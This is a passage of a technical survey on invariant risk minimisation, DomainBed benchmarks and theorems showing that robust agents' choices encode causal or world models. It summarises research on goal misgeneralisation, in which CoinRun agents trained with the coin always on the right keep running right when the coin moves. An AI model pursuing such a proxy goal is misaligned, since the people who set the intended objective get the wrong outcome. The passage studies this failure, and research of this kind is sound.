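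Finding all the invariant rules may not settle which one to use. In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, the best prediction from X₁ alone is always 0.3X₁ and the best prediction from X₂ alone is always 0.3X₂. The first rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies across environments between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in the training environments, IRM selects the second rule. In a new environment, that rule's loss can approach 0.50, the loss from always predicting 0.

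### How much data two environments need

Sampling noise breaks exact invariance. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. IRM finds the digit rule from these environments. When they changed these rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample, the only rule that still satisfied the linear constraint exactly was the one that always predicts 0. The best coefficient on the digit now differed across environments (0.51, 0.49 and 0.498), so the digit rule was no longer exactly invariant. With about 7,500 images per environment, the typical sampling error in the digit's rate is half a percentage point.

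In practice, a learner has to tolerate small violations of invariance, so it needs enough data to tell a small violation from a real one. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* measured how much data this takes on Colored MNIST, with the same two training environments and test environment and 1,000 to 60,000 training images. The best possible rule that ignores colour has an error of 25%.

| Training images | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, IRM |
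|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% |

With 5,000 images IRM had no advantage, and with 30,000 it did about as well as guessing. With 60,000 its accuracy was 67.2%, close to what Arjovsky and colleagues reported. Ordinary training barely improved with more data, because colour remains the better predictor in the training environments.

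The paper also tested variants of the dataset. In one, the colour depended on the noise that flips the label instead of on the label itself. IRM's error was still 44.9% with 60,000 images, compared with 67.6% for ordinary training. In another, the label always matched the digit, and colour and label were linked only through the selection of images. This made the relation between image and label the same in every environment, and both methods did well, with errors of 9.6% for IRM and 8.2% for ordinary training.

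The theory in the paper matches this pattern. When the whole image has a fixed relation to the label, the two methods need about the same amount of data. When it does not, ordinary training converges to the wrong rule in the paper's linear and polynomial models, while IRM gets close to the right one if the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the violation it tolerates. For n input dimensions, this result uses 2n environments and a total sample of order n². For polynomial models of degree p, the number of environments grows as n^p and the sample as n^(2p). These are upper bounds on what is needed, and the experiments succeeded with far fewer environments, using only two.

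Like EILLS, IRM needs more data when the environments are similar, because the colour rule then violates invariance by less. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, the best rule based on colour alone has an average squared gradient of 0.0049. If the rates are 90% and 89%, it is about 80 times smaller. To exclude the colour rule, ε has to shrink by the same factor, so the bound on the number of examples rises by a factor of about 6,000. This increase is pessimistic, because a direct comparison of the two rates needs about 100 images per environment in the first case and 7,500 in the second, or 75 times as many. Even so, IRM needed tens of thousands of images for a difference that a simple count could detect with a few hundred, which suggests that most of the images were needed to train the network.

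### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for learning from several environments, but had tested these on different datasets with different tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common benchmark, DomainBed, and used it to compare nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Each dataset consists of several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

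They also compared three ways of choosing the hyperparameters. The table shows two averages of accuracy on the hidden domain, one over the test domains of Colored MNIST and one over all seven datasets.

| How hyperparameters were chosen | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All datasets, ordinary | All datasets, IRM | All datasets, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
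| Accuracy on a training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy on the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, no method improved on ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the hyperparameters. They do not claim that improvement is impossible. They suspect that ordinary training did well largely because they used larger networks and more data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) than most earlier work.

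The Colored MNIST columns also show that IRM is hard to tune with few environments. IRM clearly beat ordinary training only when it was tuned using the test domain. Models that use colour score higher on images from the training domains, so tuning on those images favours settings that switch the penalty off. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so if one is hidden for testing and another is left out for tuning, IRM trains on a single environment and its penalty has nothing to compare. Two training environments can therefore be enough to identify the digit but too few to tune IRM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* tuned on images from the training domains and still got good results, probably because every penalty weight it tried was at least 10,000.

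DomainBed is weak evidence against invariance methods in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the six other datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. In that case, ordinary training already aims at the right rule. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* adds that domains such as photographs and sketches of birds may have so little in common that there is nothing to compare across them.

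The benchmark also doesn't measure how many environments are needed, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not vary E within a dataset. E is two for Colored MNIST, three for several of the photographic datasets and five for Rotated MNIST, where each domain shows digits turned by a different angle. The position of the environments did matter on Rotated MNIST. Ordinary training scored about 99% when the hidden angle lay between the training angles, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°, the two ends of the range.

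### CoinRun: a few informative levels among many

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue a goal other than the intended one. Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

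The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them, so they counted as only one environment (E = 1) for separating "reach the coin" from "go right". A third rule, "go to the end wall", also fitted every training level. To find out which rule the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions at the wall. The agent's actions and its reward estimates therefore followed different rules, both of which fitted the training data.

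Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the levels. Placing it at random in 2% of them, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. Some failures remained at 2%, and they became less frequent as the share rose. The paper plots this trend but doesn't quote the failure rates.

An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it, so the rate of reaching the coin needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got it in 59.13% of the randomised levels. The paper puts this 3.63% above its baseline and suggests that the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck could explain the whole margin. If going right collects the coin in 59% of random levels, an agent that goes right loses less than 1% of the available reward when 2% of levels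 are random. That loss was still enough to change what most agents learned.

The agents were not told which levels were random, and the training included no invariance penalty. Pooling worked because one rule, reaching the coin, earns the full reward in both kinds of level. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that ordinary training has a good chance of finding the invariant rule when that rule is perfect everywhere and the data cover enough environments. In Colored MNIST, the invariant rule is wrong a quarter of the time. Replacing 2% of the training images with ones from the reversed environment would lower colour's accuracy only from 85% to 83.5%, and colour would remain the better predictor until the share passed 13%. The CoinRun figure therefore doesn't carry over to problems with noisy labels.

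The amount of variation needed also differs between games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Langosco et al., 2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coin evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But in a maze game from the same paper, where the reward was a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

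*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels that separate the goal from its proxy in three games and compared several training methods. Policies that failed to reach the true goal on those levels still earned a high return when scored on the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, training only on levels that separate the two goals hurt performance on the other levels, which the agent had never seen.

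### When nobody recorded the environments

All the invariance methods above need to know which environment each example came from. Colored MNIST shows why a learner cannot, in general, work this out from pooled data. If the two training environments are merged without recording which example came from which, the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour 15% of the time, and the two errors are independent. Merging a different pair of environments gives exactly the same probability for every combination of digit, colour and label. In that pair, the colour is wrong 15% of the time in both environments, while the digit is wrong 20% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The digit is invariant in the original pair and the colour is invariant in the other, so no algorithm can tell from the merged data which feature is invariant, even with unlimited examples.

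Other details of the images might reveal which environment each one came from. Handwriting could do so if the two environments had different writers. But grouping images by handwriting doesn't guarantee that the groups differ in how colour relates to the label.

The most reliable extra information is a recorded variable that allows a safe split, like the distance to college in the education data. An assumption about which feature a network learns first is less reliable. If ordinary training learns colour, the learner can split the images into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in the first group and none in the second, while the digit predicts it correctly for 75% of the images in both, so an invariance method will choose the digit. But if the digit is the stronger signal, as in the failing case of Kamath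 and colleagues, the network learns the digit first. The same split then makes the digit look unstable and colour look invariant, so the method chooses colour.

A learner can also create an environment by recolouring every image at random. This is a hard intervention on colour, so using colour no longer helps a model fit the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the practitioner happens to remove the right ones. Recolouring requires someone to know, or guess, that colour is the problem.

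Unlabelled data from a second environment can also help. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained with a method called ACE first learned on levels with the coin on the right, then continued learning on levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information. The paper presents this as correct goal generalisation. The agent can learn from the second set of levels that the coin and the right-hand end are separate, but not which one earns the reward, so the method still needs its own rule for choosing between them.

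## Agents with low regret under every local shift

The CoinRun agents did well on their training levels but kept running to the right when the coin moved. Richens and Everitt (ICLR 2024) studied the opposite case, asking what an agent must have learned if it keeps doing well under a very large family of changes to its environment. They proved that the agent's choices under all those changes determine the causal graph and its probabilities, exactly if the choices are optimal and approximately if they are nearly optimal. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

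### Decision tasks as causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special nodes: the agent's decision D and the utility U, a number that depends on D and on some of the other variables. Arrows into D come from the variables that the agent can see when it decides. In image classification, the pixels and the true label are ordinary variables, the predicted label is the decision, and the utility is the negative of the loss. A policy specifies what the agent does for each thing it might see.

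Richens and Everitt assume that every variable has finitely many possible values and that the list of variables includes every common cause of any two of them. The agent need not see them all. They add two assumptions about the task:

- *The task is unmediated.* The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Classification qualifies, because guessing a label does not change it. Driving does not, because a car's movements change the traffic around it.
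- *The best policy depends on the environment.* At least two distributions of the variables have different best policies. This excludes tasks where one decision is always best. It also excludes tasks where the agent sees everything its payoff depends on, since an agent that sees Y before guessing Y doesn't need to know what causes Y.

The environment is changed by local interventions, each of which applies a fixed function to one variable's value without reference to the other variables, for example setting it to 0, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because defining other kinds can require knowing the causal graph. An intervention that makes Y depend on X, for instance, would create a cycle if Y already causes X. They also allow mixtures, which pick one of several local interventions at random with given probabilities, and shifts that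 hide some of the agent's inputs.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility, including variables that matter only because they affect what the agent sees.

In Theorem 2, the agent may have a regret of up to δ in each shifted environment. The agent's policies then determine an approximate model. When δ is small, the error in each probability is at most proportional to δ. The approximate graph omits arrows whose effects are too weak to distinguish from this error, but it never contains a false arrow.

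Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can work out the best policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

The first two theorems are the surprising ones. They show that an observer who sees only how the agent's decision responds to the shifts can reconstruct causal relations among variables that neither the observer nor the agent can see.

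"Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the task's probabilities and utilities come from a continuous distribution. In Richens and Everitt's exception, X sets the variance of Y, Y always has mean zero, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X changes the utility's variance but not its mean, so the best decision stays the same and the agent's choices carry no information about X. Strictly, this example also violates the second assumption, because the largest D is best whatever Y is.

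A cleaner exception is an agent that earns 1 for guessing Z correctly, plus a bonus equal to an unrelated variable Y whatever it guesses. The task satisfies both assumptions, but we can't learn anything about Y from the agent's choices. Such cases have probability zero only if the utilities are random numbers. People often design tasks whose utilities include terms that the decision doesn't affect, so a result that holds for "almost all" tasks may not cover the ones they design.

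### How a change of decision reveals a probability

This small example is not from the paper, but it uses the same argument as the proof. An agent has to guess a variable Y, which is either 0 or 1, without seeing anything. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Another variable X may be a cause of Y. Under the hard intervention do(X=1), which sets X to 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.9. An observer wants to find this probability but can only ask the agent what it would guess under various shifts.

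Under do(X=1) the agent guesses 1, and under do(Y=0) it guesses 0. These two answers reveal only that the probability is above one half. The observer therefore mixes the two shifts, applying do(Y=0) with probability q and do(X=1) otherwise. In the mixture, Y is 1 with probability 0.9(1 − q). The best guess flips from 1 to 0 where this equals one half, at q = 4/9. An observer who finds the flip at q calculates 1/(2(1 − q)), which gives 0.9. (Richens and Everitt put the weight q on the other shift, so in their notation the flip is at 5/9.)

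If the agent is allowed a regret of up to δ, it can choose either one whenever the two guesses' expected payoffs are within δ of each other, so the flip can lie anywhere in a band around 4/9.

| Regret allowed | Where the flip can lie | Estimate of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.439 to 0.450 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.417 to 0.472 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.389 to 0.500 | 0.82 to 1 |

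The estimates run from 0.9/(1 + δ) to 0.9/(1 − δ), so for small δ the error is roughly proportional to δ, as in Theorem 2. An agent with a regret of 0.8 could always guess 0, and its answers would then be uninformative.

To find out whether X causes Y, the observer repeats the procedure with X set to 0. Suppose Y is then 1 with probability 0.2. The agent now starts by guessing 0, so the observer mixes in do(Y=1) instead, and the agent switches to guessing 1 when the mixing probability reaches 3/8. The probability of Y=1 differs between the two settings of X, so X is a cause of Y. With a regret of up to 0.1, the second estimate lies between 0.11 and 0.27, well below the first, so the observer can still conclude that X causes Y. If the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.85, the ranges would overlap and the observer would have to leave out the arrow from X to Y.

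The general proof works backwards from the utility, one arrow at a time. Suppose a third variable Z causes X, and X is 1 with probability p = 0.8 when Z is set to 1. The observer, who doesn't know p, sets Z to 1, leaves X and Y free, and finds from the flip that Y is 1 with probability 0.76. The observer already knows the effect of X on Y, so solving 0.76 = 0.2 + 0.7p gives p = 0.8. Fixing all variables not on the path ensures that the procedure finds direct causes.

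Errors grow at each step, because the calculation divides by the strength of a link. With a regret of 0.1, the estimate for X given Z ranges from 0.70 to 0.92 even if the effect of X on Y is known exactly. Ten links of strength 0.7 multiply an error in the probability of Y by about 35. The error is still proportional to δ, as Theorem 2 states, but δ may have to be tiny to keep the error small for distant causes.

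Variables that only inform the agent need a slightly different test. Suppose the agent can see a symptom that occurs half the time when Y is 1. The observer applies do(Y=1) with weight 1 − q and, with weight q, a shift that sets Y to 0 and makes the symptom appear. An agent that sees the symptom compares 0.5(1 − q) for Y = 1 with q for Y = 0, so its decision changes at q = 1/3. The observer can then recover the symptom's probability of 0.5 as q/(1 − q).

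### The paper's example and simulation

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with a yes/no decision whose utility depends on two hidden yes/no variables, X and Y. They suggest thinking of X and Y as diseases and the decision as whether to give a pain reliever, whose benefit depends on which diseases the patient has. The observer knows what the variables are and knows the utility function, but doesn't know how common each disease is or whether one causes the other.

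Suppose that once X is cured, the drug adds 3 points for a patient who has Y and takes away 1 point for a patient who doesn't. If half the patients have Y, the average gain is 1 point and the doctor prescribes the drug. Now mix in a shift that cures everyone of both diseases, with weight q. The average gain becomes (1 − q) − q, and the doctor stops prescribing at q = 1/2. The observer infers the original gain of 1 point from this value of q, and then infers the share of patients with Y from that gain.

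Four such flips give the probability of Y with X absent and with X present, and the probability of X with Y absent and with Y present. The arrow runs from X to Y if setting X changes the probability of Y, and from Y to X if setting Y changes the probability of X. The four probabilities also determine how often the two diseases occur together. In practice, treatments can only remove a disease, but the algorithm also uses shifts that give a disease to every patient.

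Richens and Everitt tested this algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables joined by an arrow in a random direction. To simulate an imperfect agent, they calculated the best decision for each shift but picked at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret. They measured regret as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When the allowed regret was 30% of that difference, the algorithm found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing.

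The simulation supports the claim that even rough competence reveals a lot, but only in an easy case. With two variables there are no distant causes, and an arrow was always present, so the algorithm only had to choose its direction. The agents were formulas with added noise, so the simulation doesn't show that a trained network would behave the same way.

### Counting the shifts

A yes/no variable has four local interventions: leaving it alone, setting it to 0, setting it to 1, and swapping the two values. Two such variables allow 16 combinations, and ten allow 1,048,576. A mixture can put any weights on these combinations, so even a single variable has a continuum of shifts. Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the agent has low regret under every one of these shifts.

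An observer can locate a flip approximately from finitely many answers. In the guessing example, the observer could try q = 0.5, where the agent guesses 0, then 0.25 and 0.375, where it guesses 1, and continue halving the interval. Ten questions locate the flip to within 1/1024 and the probability of 0.9 to within about 0.002. Richens and Everitt instead draw q at random many times and record how often each decision comes up, which would take about 259,000 questions for a standard error of 1/1024. In the example with two diseases, the observer must locate four flips, which takes 40 questions.

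The agent has to be competent in every environment the search could reach, not only in 40 of them, because the observer chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. With ten steps, the search could visit any of 1,023 values of q. If the probability were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the flip would be at 1/6, and the search would branch differently at the second question.

Someone who already knew the answer could choose ten values of q that close in on 4/9 and train an agent to respond correctly at those points, even if it failed everywhere else. An observer could recover the probability of 0.9 from the agent's responses, but only because the trainer had used the answer to choose the points. An observer who did not know the answer and had to choose the values in advance would need all 1,023 of them for the same precision, and a new set for every flip.

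### Shifts assumed and environments trained on

These shifts are not training environments. The theorems describe what a robust agent's behaviour encodes, but they don't give E, the number of training environments needed to produce such an agent. An agent might learn from very few environments and still perform well under a continuum of shifts. If its training data identify the causal model, then by Theorem 3 it has enough information to find a good policy for every shift. The earlier results on whole graphs, where three environments can be enough, show that this is possible in principle, although they concern continuous variables and Richens and Everitt assume discrete ones.

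The theorems imply that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all local shifts. Otherwise, the model could be recovered from the learned policies, so the data would determine it. In the earlier Gaussian pair, setting X to 2 gives Y a mean of either 8 or 0, depending on which variable is the cause. An agent that knows only the joint distribution has a squared-error regret of at least 16 in one of the two cases, whatever it predicts for Y.

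Richens and Everitt make the same point about a classifier whose label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They add that unlabelled data from the shifted environments could reveal the direction of causation, because if intervening on the label changes the distribution of the features, the label must be a cause of them. Counting only labelled training environments can therefore miss some of the information a learner has.

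An agent may not learn the causal model even when its training data identify it. Richens and Everitt argue that training for reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, since it cannot generalise without one. They note that this doesn't mean a simple reward signal is enough, and they leave open whether current training methods are. The Colored MNIST experiments are a reason for caution, because networks trained with IRM on too few images relied on colour even though the two environments identified the digit.

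### Objections to the premises and the conclusion

The theorems assume the agent is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to see what has changed. They argue that this assumption makes their result stronger, because coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one, so anything an agent must know for the easier task it must also know for the harder one.

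That reasoning is correct, but for many tasks no agent could meet the harder standard. The agent in the guessing example sees nothing, so unless it is told the shift, it has to guess the same way under do(X=1) and do(Y=0). The best it can do is guess 1 with probability 4/9, which gives a regret of 0.44 under both shifts. An agent in the real world has to infer the shift from what it sees, and it may not see enough. For such an agent, the theorem holds only vacuously, because its premise is false.

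*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers unknown shifts. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a sequence of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the state of the world. The planner keeps a joint probability distribution over the state and the shift that has occurred. Over a finite number of steps, the value function is piecewise linear and convex in these probabilities, as in an ordinary POMDP, so standard planning techniques still apply. Because the planner has a causal model from the start, the framework does not address whether every successful agent must have one.

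**No common cause is missing.** Suppose X and Y are both copies of a hidden fair coin H, and H is not on the list of variables. Setting X doesn't change Y, and setting Y doesn't change X. The algorithm for two variables would conclude that they are independent, when they always agree. Richens and Everitt reply that a complete list always exists and that the agent doesn't have to observe everything on it. But the agent still has to cope with shifts in every variable on the list, including the hidden ones, and the observer has to know that those variables exist.

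**The observer knows the utility.** This assumption matters because, as the CoinRun experiments showed, the goal an agent pursues may differ from the intended one. Suppose the agent in the guessing example values a correct 1 twice as much as a correct 0, and the true probability of Y under do(X=1) is 0.6. It then flips at q = 4/9, as would an agent that values both equally when the probability is 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes equal values will infer 0.9 instead of 0.6, and no question about mixtures of these two shifts will reveal the mistake.

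Richens and Everitt write in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. They prove that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that anyone who has the policy for every shift can answer any question that the causal model could answer. A table that lists the best decision for every shift would satisfy this, even though nothing in the table represents a cause or an effect. The theorems therefore don't show that an agent stores the model in a recognisable form or uses it to make decisions.

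Evidence about whether an agent uses a compact internal representation has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predictions changed to match, even for positions that could not have come up in training. For a real agent with limited memory, a compact representation is more plausible than a table with an entry for each of a continuum of shifts, but that is an argument about efficiency and is not part of the theorems.

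The weaker reading is still useful because, if a system robustly controls something that people do not understand, such as a plasma, the proof gives a procedure for extracting a causal model from its choices. Richens and Everitt have demonstrated this procedure only on the small simulated tasks, and the number of questions it requires grows quickly with the number of variables.

### When the agent's actions change its environment

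Most control problems violate the assumption that the decision does not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such mediated tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of Theorem 1 for them in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (NeurIPS).

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan from the same year, gives a small example. The decision D affects B, B may affect A, and the agent earns 1 if D matches A. To find out whether B affects A, the observer sets B to 0, which cuts the link from D to B, so the decision no longer influences A. The rest works as before. The flip shows that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is set to 0. This probability is 0.1 when B is set to 1, so B causes A.

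The procedure doesn't recover the effect of D on B. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as a simplified version of their lawn sprinkler example shows. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the grass is wet and pays a small cost for using the sprinkler. In one world, the grass is wet with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler runs and 0.4 if it doesn't. In another, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. The sprinkler adds 0.5 to the probability in both worlds, so the best decision is the same in both under every mixture of local interventions on the grass. The agent's choices depend only on this difference, so an observer can't recover the two probabilities from them. An agent can therefore choose optimally under all these shifts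 without encoding the probability that the grass is wet.

The result is also less general than Theorem 2 because it requires the agent's policy to be optimal for every mixture. Ceriscioli and Mohan say they are working on the case of small regret. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, since in the worst case it tries every combination of values of the other variables. Knowing some of the arrows in advance reduces the work.

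The method also applies to environments with several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed and depend on what those agents see, the observer can treat their decisions as ordinary variables. One robust agent is then enough to recover the causal model, which the observer can use to work out the best policies for the others.

For decisions over time, Ceriscioli and Mohan treat two successive steps as a single diagram, with the earlier decision following a fixed policy. If the rules of the environment do not change over time, the arrows within and between these two steps describe the whole process. If the rules do change, studying only two steps may be misleading. In their example, an agent controls irrigation on a farm. Rain already saturates the soil in the wet season, so an observer who studied two wet-season days would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture. Finding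 the effect would require an agent that is also optimal under every shift in the dry season.

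## Average regret and finite sets of tests

A tester cannot check an agent's regret under a continuum of shifts, but can average its scores on a finite list of tasks. An agent with a good average may still fail some of the tasks. Several recent theorems show that one can recover a model from an agent that meets only this weaker standard. Most of them vary the agent's goal within a single environment, so they also bear on whether many goals can replace many environments.

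### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an environment with finitely many states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are to reach certain states, either eventually or at the next step. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is the goal's depth, and a single goal can also be to complete at least one of several sequences.

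The agent has a failure rate of δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) reveals P to within 0.07 at depth 1,001.

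Like the proof about shifts, this proof looks for the point where the agent's choice changes, but it varies a count k instead of a mixing weight. Suppose P = 0.3 and the goal requires the agent to try action a in state s 20 times. The agent first chooses L or R. If it chooses L, it achieves the goal when at most k of the 20 tries lead to s′, and if it chooses R, it achieves the goal when more than k do.

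| k | Chance of winning with L | Chance of winning with R | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | R |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | R |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | L |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | L |

The best agent switches at k = 6, and the observer estimates P as (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 might switch at k = 5, which gives 0.225. More tries give a finer estimate but require deeper goals. Twenty tries already require a goal of depth 41, because in each try the agent must return to s and then land in the right place.

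Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices put no bound on P if the agent is optimal only for goals about the next state. Its choices are all consistent with an environment where every action has the same effect, and P could be anything in such an environment.

### Extracting the model from a trained agent

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents estimated the transition probabilities from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and used those estimates to plan. The extraction algorithm received only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error of the probabilities it recovered.

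| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every training length and goal depth, the agents failed some goals completely (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extraction still worked because their average regret was low.

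The error stops falling beyond a depth of about 100, where it roughly equals the error in the agent's own estimates. Ten thousand steps give about 100 observations of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. The algorithm therefore seems to recover whatever model the agent has, including its mistakes. These agents were built with an explicit model, so the experiment supports the extraction method but doesn't test the claim that agents trained without a model must acquire one. That claim rests on the proof.

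The experiment also used simpler goals than the proof. In the example above, such a goal would be to miss s′ 20 times in a row or to hit it k times in a row. The best agent switches between the two at k = 6, where it would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Since regret is measured as a fraction of the best agent's success rate, choosing wrongly between two very unlikely outcomes can count as total failure, which may explain some of the cases where δ = 1.

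### From every goal to the average goal

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, as long as δ is below ½. Some limit on δ is unavoidable because an agent that tosses a coin between L and R wins half the time for every k, and so at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices carry no information. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master. The either-or goal with 20 tries allows about a million different sequences of hits and misses, but goals that join only two sequences are enough, with an error of order (log n)/n.

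*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal. Its theorem limits only the average regret over a fixed list of either-or goals, called a diagnostic family, with one goal for each combination of state, action, next state and threshold k. The list grows as n|A||S|², for n tries, |A| actions and |S| states. For example, 10 states and 4 actions give 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transitions. With n = 20, each transition has 20 informative thresholds, which makes 8,000 goals, or 8,400 including k = 20, where L is certain to win.

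Let δ̄ be the average normalised regret, meaning the share of the best agent's success rate that the agent loses, averaged with equal weight over the whole list. The average error of the recovered probabilities is then at most

2t · (average of √(P(1 − P)/n)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ can be any number between 0 and ½.

Near the switching point, where the better opening wins with a chance below ½ + γ, L and R both win about half the time. A wrong choice there adds almost no regret, so an agent with low average regret may still make one. The first part of the bound therefore allows for wrong choices at all of these thresholds. At the other thresholds, a wrong choice adds a regret of at least c, so the agent can choose wrongly on at most a share δ̄/c of the list.

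The bound is loose when n is small. With ten states, the ten probabilities for each action sum to 1, so an observer who guessed zero for every transition would have an average error of 0.1. At n = 20 the bound can exceed 0.1 even for a perfect agent, although in the example the perfect agent gave 0.275 for a true value of 0.3, an error of only 0.025. At n = 400 with an average regret of 1%, the bound is about 0.07, but the list contains 160,000 goals.

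### What an average can hide

Nayebi's theorem depends heavily on the list, which gives every transition the same weight, however rarely the agent would meet it in practice. Even so, the theorem bounds only the average error, not the error on any particular transition. Suppose the agent acts as if P were 0 for the transition whose true probability is 0.3. It then opens wrongly for k = 0 to 5, and its normalised regrets on those six goals sum to 4.8. Over 8,400 goals, this adds only 0.0006 to the average.

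The problem is worse if the tester draws shifts from a distribution in which some mechanism rarely matters. Suppose an agent has to guess Y, which is 0 or 1, and knows which shift has occurred. Y has two causes, X and Z. When Z = 0, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if X = 1 and 0.2 if X = 0. When Z = 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.1 whatever X is. The tester sets X to 0 or 1 equally often and sets Z to 1 in 1% of the shifts. The agent doesn't know that Z affects Y and always guesses that Y equals X.

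| Shift | Share of tests | Best success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, Z = 0 | 49.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X = 0, Z = 0 | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| X = 1, Z = 1 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
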